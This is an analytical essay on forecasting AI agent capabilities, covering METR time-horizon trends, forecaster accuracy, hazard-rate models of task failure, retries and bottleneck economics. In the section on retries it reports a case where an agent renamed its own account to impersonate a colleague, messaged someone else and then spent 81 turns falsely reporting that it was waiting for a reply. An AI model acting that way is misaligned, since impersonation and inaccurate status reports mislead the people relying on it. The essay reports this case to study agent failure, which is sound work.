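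The January revision raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals, but only for a few months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. So the chart was least precise for the newest models, which matter most for judging whether growth is speeding up.

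The human times are uncertain too. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at a task, but Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks it had to rely on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take more than eight hours.

If an engineer gives up on a task after six hours, the task would presumably have taken that engineer longer. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in these task times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

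Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is because, if every recorded human time is 30% too short, every horizon is also 30% too short, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. METR's calculation about its uncertain times therefore matters little for the trend, provided the errors are about the same percentage for short and long tasks.

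METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and recent models have improved faster than the chart shows. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. The METR author argues that such errors can't change the long-run rate much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. This argument is weaker for recent years, because horizons grew by only about six and a half doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A twofold error confined to the long tasks would therefore change the measured growth over that period by around 15%. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author, has raised the same worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

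### What a longer horizon would mean

A forecast of month-long tasks also assumes that each doubling in task length will be about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing $\log_2 t$ in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, so that difficulty did not have to rise steadily with human time. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. The new version also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the original, with higher average performance on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

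Their model also gives each AI an ability score, separate from any conversion into minutes. When they rescaled these scores, the scores matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. So the chart may be a good record of software ability but a less accurate one of the length of task that models can complete. The steady line that forecasters extrapolate could therefore continue while the meaning of its numbers changes.

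METR's January tasks went up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise with length in the same way beyond that. If week-long tasks are barely harder than day-long ones, a slight improvement would take models from day-long tasks to week-long ones. The horizon would barely grow, even as models improved a great deal, if difficulty rose steeply over that range.

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. It is nearly impossible for several people to split the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it, but they can divide a month-long software project by writing a design document and building the parts in parallel. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work,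 because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

The comparison with human work also becomes vague at this length. The METR author notes that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR could not distinguish the two because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

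### Work that the trend leaves out

The same model can have very different horizons on different kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software but, by one estimate, about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

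A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If screen-based tasks improve at the same rate as software, they would trail software by 19 to 24 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by more than three years if it is seven months. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, which gives this calculation some support. But a forecaster who applies the software trend to office work in general could be years too early, even if the software forecast is right.

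For some work, the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether an AI can do it, so a time horizon means little. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships for video understanding and for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's author doesn't know why.

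Work that depends on judgment causes a more persistent problem. In one of METR's November 2026 tests, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than humans. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

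METR's main tasks are also ones that a computer can grade, so the trend follows the kind of work that developers can most easily train their models to do. According to the note on limits, this is hard to avoid, because a test that doesn't overstate real performance would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training exercises. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

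Users may also need much more than 50% reliability. GPT-5's horizon was over two hours at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. Some tasks aren't worth handing to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. One way to estimate these horizons from the same data is to model the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next small part of a task.

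### When the pace itself changes

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it at the same rate. But changes in training methods can speed growth up or slow it down. If developers use a tiny share of their computation on a promising new method, they can increase that amount tenfold several times in quick succession. They can't do this once the method takes up most of their computation, and growth that depended on those increases may slow down.

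Forecasters can know that a new method is coming and still misjudge how much it will add. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described what had seemed a reasonably compelling case for very fast progress in 2025. With far more reinforcement learning and successful large training runs, models might have reached an eight-hour time horizon by August. Developers did scale up both, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours on the tasks METR then used. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up without any very large jump. The first measurement above eight hours came with Opus 4.6 the following February, about six months later than in Greenblatt's fast case.

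AI could also change the pace by doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's central finding that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. If the speed-up applied fully to time horizons and lasted, a factor of two would halve every waiting time, and a factor of 1.3 would shorten it by less than a quarter.

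Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The finding is a strong reason to doubt that the doubling time will stay constant, but it does little to help forecasters choose a new one.

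A slight speeding up or slowing down of progress can shift the forecast date by years. If every doubling takes seven months, going from one hour to 167 hours takes about four years and four months. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes a little over three years. If each takes 10% longer instead, it takes nearly six. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It also saw no sign of a slowdown, but one is still possible because an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part.

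The choice matters most in forecasts that assume accelerating growth. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Its developers later built a model to forecast when AI will be able to automate coding. One of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, and according to METR's author, changing it can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050. There is very little data to estimate it from.

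### How forecasters have done

People can depart from a trend line to allow for new methods, bottlenecks and reasons to distrust a benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how well they do this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts. The institute's 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the forecasts that had come due.

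Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The institute looked at three benchmark scores and at whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given what happened a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

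It is fairer to count these four misses as one large miss, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four events. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have missed on every question. If the events had been independent, each with a 10% probability, all four would have happened only once in ten thousand tries. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money and attention to the field.

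Later forecasters had more warning but still underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but also expected too little. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

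The 62-point miss is a poor measure of how wrong the forecast was, because benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A forecast whose timing is off by a year can miss by a few points at either end of that curve and by more than half the scale in the middle. The number of months between the date for which 32% was forecast and the date when models passed it would be a better guide for correcting the next forecast.

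Some forecasters also clearly expected too much. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Greenblatt's eight-hour case failed, and so did part of *AI 2027*. One commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025), compared the scenario with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario's path required 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual figure was 75%, roughly half the expected gain. Another commenter noted that the scenario's accelerating curve implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

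These counterexamples come mostly from people who already expected fast progress, which makes them hard to compare with the tournament. Superforecasters in 2022 predicted much slower progress than occurred, while the boldest forecasters in early 2025 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred over the next few months. Most forecasts of benchmark scores have come from people between these two groups or on the slower side, and have tended to predict scores later than models reached them. The size and even the direction of the error depend on who made the forecast, so this record doesn't justify moving every benchmark forecast earlier.

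### Late on scores, early on effects?

There is reasonable evidence that people underestimate how soon AI will pass tests, though it comes from a small number of exercises that all cover the same few years of unusually fast progress. Many also believe that people overestimate how soon AI will change the world, but it is difficult to find even a handful of scored forecasts on this.

The most direct evidence comes from Naam, who compares the *AI 2027* scenario with the length of task that AI completes at an 80% success rate in real research work inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's task lengths were 111 times too long for OpenAI and 114 times too long for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks did better, but Naam finds that the gap was growing. For September 2026, Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores gives a task length of 26.7 hours at the same success rate, which is 133 times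 the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work.

The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it doesn't quite compare a forecast with an outcome. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of scores, so the ratio depends on that conversion. The companies' internal work also involves a different mix of tasks than the benchmarks do. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. The comparison concerns whether AI can complete real tasks, which is still some way from affecting the economy or public safety.

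The same scenario was too slow by another measure. Mowshowitz writes that METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Faster research is a practical effect, and it apparently arrived early. But METR's measure of the acceleration relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, so this might be another case of benchmark scores rising faster than forecast. Both commentators could be right if AI is speeding up progress on tests much more than it is extending the length of real tasks it can do reliably.

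Revenue is a cleaner example, and it goes against the popular view. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Revenue doesn't measure how much useful work customers got, but it is hard to attribute entirely to enthusiasm. Some evidence points the other way, such as the study of programmers who felt faster while AI was slowing them down, but it shows that people misjudged work they had already done, not that they made a bad forecast.

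The few forecasts of effects that people can score are also an unrepresentative sample. Benchmark forecasts usually name a test, a score and a date, so anyone can check them. Predictions about jobs, science or crime are often too vague to check, and the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about biological risk involve events so rare that a year without one is little evidence of who was right. Deadlines skew the sample further, because forecasts of early change can be scored first. A 2024 prediction that AI would replace most programmers by 2026 has plainly missed, but nobody can say yet whether a prediction of the same change for 2045 will prove just as wrong by being too late.

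## How does the chance of success fall as a task gains steps?

METR's headline figure doesn't show how likely an AI agent with a two-hour time horizon is to complete a full day's work, or how long a task can be if the agent needs to succeed 99 times in 100. Researchers have tried to estimate both with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines run.

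### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of this kind. Suppose that an agent must get every part of a task right, and that its hazard rate, $\lambda$, is the same for every minute of human work, whatever has happened so far. If a task of length $t$ consists of $n$ small pieces, the agent gets through each piece with a probability of about $1 - \lambda t/n$. As the pieces become smaller, the chance of getting through all of them approaches

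$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and it works like a radioactive half-life. The chance of success halves each time the task grows by another $T_{50}$, so the two-hour agent completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through each day's work has only a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

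The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate $q$:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For the agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, these are 39 minutes, 18 minutes and 1 minute 44 seconds. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

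AI therefore becomes highly reliable at a task much later than it reaches a 50% chance of success. The 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about six doublings. Ord estimated this lag at roughly four years when horizons doubled every seven months. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR estimated in November 2026, the lag would be a little under two years.

Ord drew these curves over METR's original results and found, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The predicted 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 19 minutes, compared with the 15 METR measured. The match is worse for GPT-5, with 44 minutes predicted and 25 measured.

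The people who attempted METR's tasks didn't fit the constant-hazard model well either. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the graph may have combined people of different ability, so that the results for long tasks came mostly from the best of them.

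### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

People often use the compounding of errors to argue that AI agents will never manage long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the argument around. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $q$ is

$$H = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}.$$

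| Accuracy on each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that accuracy has a ceiling of 100% while task length has none, so the same progress can appear to level off on one measure and grow without limit on the other. An engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours will eventually notice little difference between a good model and a better one, but an engineer who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible will still notice the improvement.

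Fogelson and colleagues estimate from a standard scaling law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. If training computation grew fourfold each year, the length of tasks that models can complete would double only about every three years. It has actually doubled in months, so if the estimate is even roughly right, most of the growth has come from something other than larger training runs, such as teaching models to reason before they act.

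Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The model had to look up a number and add it, and needed no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

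The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when the record had no errors, but got worse when it was full of them. A likely reason is that training teaches models to continue a text in the way it has been going.

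This rising hazard makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. It disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with an 80% success rate and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six. If the chance of an error was the same at every step, GPT-5 got 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet got 99.95%. A test of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them, although GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long. These figures come from an artificial task with only one correct path, so they don't show how many steps of ordinary office work either model could manage.

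### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines that become more or less likely to fail with age:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/a)^{\kappa}}.$$

The scale $a$ sets how long an agent typically lasts, and the shape $\kappa$ sets how its hazard changes over time. If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard rises if $\kappa$ is above 1, as with a car part wearing out, and falls if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. These values suggest that an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute, and that this drop is steeper for humans. The shape didn't improve as models got better, though their overall error rate fell a great deal.

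The shape matters little near the 50% horizon and a lot away from it. These are the predictions for three workers who all have a two-hour horizon:

| | Constant hazard ($\kappa$ = 1) | Typical AI model ($\kappa$ = 0.6) | Human ($\kappa$ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 12-minute tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |

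Ord accepted the result in February. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explained that a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit at least as well, so a better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive. He was convinced because the shape parameter was below 1 for every model.

The bottom row of the table gives a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is absurd for a competent person, so such curves may mislead far from the middle of the data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted another seven better. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, and the data favour neither curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared the two on tasks left out of the fitting and found that they again did about equally well.

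Failures on easy tasks can also distort the whole curve. METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its results, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few odd failures no longer flattened the curve. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

In a 2025 footnote, Ord mentioned a deeper problem with reading the hazard off these curves. Pooling hard and easy tasks can make a constant hazard seem to decline. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The hazard is constant in every task, but the pooled success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks, 36% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. The agent seems to have a 42% chance of failing in the first hour, a 23% chance in the second and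 only about an 8% chance per hour between the fourth and the eighth. This happens because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved in November that this problem affects all such curves. Any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. More generally, the hazard within each task could have any shape parameter equal to or above the fitted one. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises steeply, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which. Zhao proved a similar result for METR's curve. Hamilton's numbers may still summarize well how often agents succeed on a mixed set of tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

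Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, though researchers disagree about how much. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute on tasks picked at random, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their figure of 15 minutes already reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent AIs about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

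### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish a mix of easier and harder tasks from a change within each task. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance of success on every run, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs will succeed half of the time.

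METR typically runs each agent several times on each task, and the results usually match. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard, about 60% of these sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

Zhao used this agreement to test whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. If it stays constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the agent should be as likely to succeed at both short runs as at the long one. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first, so the single task that is as hard as two one-hour runs is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, that task is longer.

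On METR's older set of tasks, the matching task for GPT-5 was about 74 minutes long (95% interval: 65 to 87 minutes). That is well short of 120 minutes, which suggests a rising hazard. Results for all five leading models on those tasks pointed in the same direction, and Zhao found no model, old or new, whose interval clearly indicated a falling hazard.

Both findings depend on assumptions that can't be checked from the data. Runs of the same task must be independent, which might not hold if, for example, a server fault spoils several runs at once. Zhao reduced this risk by comparing runs from different batches. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's decisions about rerunning tasks must not have depended on the results.

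The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker on METR's newer tasks. Only five leading models had enough runs in different batches, and the result was clear for three of them. When Zhao included all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks METR had timed people on, the result was not clear for any of the ten leading models.

Even a clear result could have an explanation other than a rising hazard. Four-hour tasks might be more than twice as hard as two-hour tasks from the start, rather than the same kind of task continued for longer. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues' adding task comes close to this, and its result depended on whether the model reasoned before answering.

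The agreement between runs shows that an agent that has failed a task will often fail it again, whether the hazard rises or falls during the task. This limits how much the agent can gain by retrying.

### When another try helps

If a step succeeds with probability $p$ and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Consider a task with eight steps, where the agent has a 0.9 chance on seven of them and 0.2 on the eighth. Retries affect its chance of finishing as follows:

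| What the agent can do | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try at each step | 0.10 |
| Three tries at each of the seven easy steps, one at the hard step | 0.20 |
| One try at each easy step, three at the hard step | 0.23 |
| Three full runs of the whole task | 0.26 |
| Three tries at every step | 0.48 |

With three tries at each step, each easy step becomes 99.9% reliable, and all seven together succeed 99.3% of the time. The hard step rises only to 49%, so it accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Bringing it above 90% would take 11 tries. Repeating single steps works much better than repeating the whole task, because a failure at the hard step doesn't mean redoing the seven easy ones.

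The figure of 0.48 assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this with small language models that made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over the problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had such low success rates that they stayed unsolved even after many attempts.

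An average of 0.2 can therefore be misleading. Suppose that the hard step has a 0.4 chance in half of all cases and is impossible in the other half. The average is still 0.2, but an agent with three tries at every step now finishes the task only 39% of the time, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. Feedback can make retries more effective, because an agent that reads an error message and changes its approach may have a better chance on the second try than on the first.

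The agent must also notice that it has failed. If it notices each failure with probability $d$ and otherwise carries on with the mistake, its chance of getting a step right within three tries is

$$p\left[1 + d(1-p) + d^2(1-p)^2\right].$$

When $d$ is one half, the agent misses half of its mistakes. Its chance of finishing the eight-step task falls from 0.48 to 0.21, so the agent loses most of the benefit of retrying.

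In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

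In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over a company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. More tries would not have helped, because the agent hadn't detected its mistake.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their figures exclude every case in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered. The true chance of noticing an error must be higher than these runs suggest. Another limitation is that an AI model annotated the runs. The study still helps explain why retries fail even when they carry no penalty. Returning to an earlier point would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again.

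Whether another try is possible depends on how the last one changed the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own information, which a developer can always roll back, from changes to its surroundings. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others have effects that the agent can exactly undo, and some are irreversible because no remedy exists or the remedy is impractical. A programmer's agent can restore the old code after a failed test and start again with little effort. A mathematician's agent can submit proof after proof to a program that checks them. But nobody can unsend an email to a customer, and a student usually can't resit an exam the same afternoon.

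Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8% of about a million agent actions on the company's public service as irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where retries are unusually easy, so the share may grow as agents move into other work. Even at 0.8%, more than half of all tasks with 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly.

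Retrying can do damage when an agent doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. Ordinary payment software attaches a code to each request so that the bank can ignore a duplicate. An AI agent may write a new request each time, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not match the old code. An agent restored to an earlier point can then make the same payment twice.

Many tasks allow some retries, but not unlimited ones. The app developer in the first section could have resubmitted a rejected app to Apple, but if each review took ten days, three tries would have taken a month. A laboratory can repeat a failed experiment only while it has samples and money. Someone planning a crime may get a second chance only if nobody noticed the first attempt. People also differ widely in how many attempts they can make.

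## How do several slow or scarce steps limit the whole task?

An agent that gets every step right can still be held back by a step that is slow or can handle only a little work. How much a better AI then helps depends on how the steps combine. People who disagree about bottlenecks often agree on how hard each step is but make different assumptions about how the steps combine.

### Adding, queueing and multiplying

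Suppose a project has five steps that must happen one after another. Four take 10 days each and one takes 60, so the project takes 100 days. If AI makes the four short steps ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 days. Making them instantaneous would save only four more days.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described in 1967 how little extra processors help a program if part of it must run in sequence. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the law to people working with AI agents. It has the form

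$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N},$$

where $p$ is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, $N$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole project becomes. However large $N$ gets, $S$ stays below $1/(1-p)$. In the example $p$ is 0.4, so the project can never become more than 1.67 times as fast.

Liang mentions a well-known counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is that people can use faster machines to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Suppose the four short steps produce designs and the 60-day step is a trial that can test many designs at once. AI could then let the team test ten times as many designs in the same 100 days, but only if the trial has room for them.

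The limit depends on each step's capacity, which matters most in a running pipeline, where new work keeps arriving and every step is busy with a different item. The pipeline's output equals the capacity of the step with the least capacity. If a company's programmers write 60 changes a week and its reviewers can check 10, the company releases 10. An AI that doubles the programmers' output only lengthens the queue for review. Doubling the reviewers' capacity doubles the number of releases, and adding more review capacity increases releases further until another step becomes the limit. *The Bottleneck Shift*, a short explainer, credits the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt with formalising the idea that the limit moves from one step to the next.

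A slow step can delay each task without limiting how many tasks get done. Apple took ten days to decide on the breathing-exercise app, but it reviews many apps at once, so the wait doesn't limit how many get through in a year unless the reviewers run out of time.

When every step of a task must succeed, their chances of success multiply. Suppose four steps each work half of the time and a fifth works one time in ten. The chance that all five work is about 0.6%, and doubling any one step's chance doubles the overall chance. The hardest step matters most only because its chance can rise tenfold, while each of the others can only double.

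| | Make one strong step twice as good | Make the weak step twice as good | Make all four strong steps perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times add (four steps of 10 days, one of 60) | 1.05 times as fast | 1.43 times as fast | 1.67 times as fast |
| Pipeline (four steps handle 60 items a week, one handles 10) | No change | Twice the output | No change |
| Chances multiply (four steps at 50%, one at 10%) | Twice the chance | Twice the chance | 16 times the chance |

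The claim that AI can't matter much while one hard step remains is strong for delays and pipelines, because help with the other steps can't overcome the limit set by the hard one. The claim is weaker when the steps' chances of success multiply. Help with the four easier steps raises the overall chance from 0.6% to 10%, the most the hard step allows. A single attempt will still probably fail, but if thousands of people try, about sixteen times as many will succeed.

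Which rule applies often depends on whether people can try again. A five-day step that works half of the time takes ten days on average if people can repeat it until it works, and a six-day step that works one time in ten takes 60. The first and last rows of the table can therefore describe the same project. If AI made the four easier steps certain to work, people with one attempt at each step would finish sixteen times as often, while people with unlimited attempts would finish in an average of 80 days instead of 100. Two forecasters who agree on how long each step takes and how often it works could still disagree about whether the AI mattered, because they assume different numbers of attempts.

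### One formula for weak links

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

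Here $Y$ is output, $X_i$ is the work done at step $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ reflect each step's importance and add up to one. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, output approaches the smallest $X_i$, as in a pipeline. At $\sigma = 1/2$ the formula is a version of Amdahl's law, because it adds up the steps' times, which are the reciprocals of their speeds. At $\sigma = 1$ it becomes the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its weight. This is milder than multiplying probabilities, since doubling one of five equally weighted inputs raises output by only 15%.

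When $\sigma$ is below 1, every input is a weak link, one that other inputs can't fully replace, so that its scarcity caps total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume a value of 0.3 for the tasks that make up the American economy. They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of these tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of GDP, output would grow by a factor of

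$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

At $\sigma = 1/2$, this is the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% at $\sigma = 1/2$ and by less than 1% at $\sigma = 0.3$. Infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at $\sigma = 0.3$.

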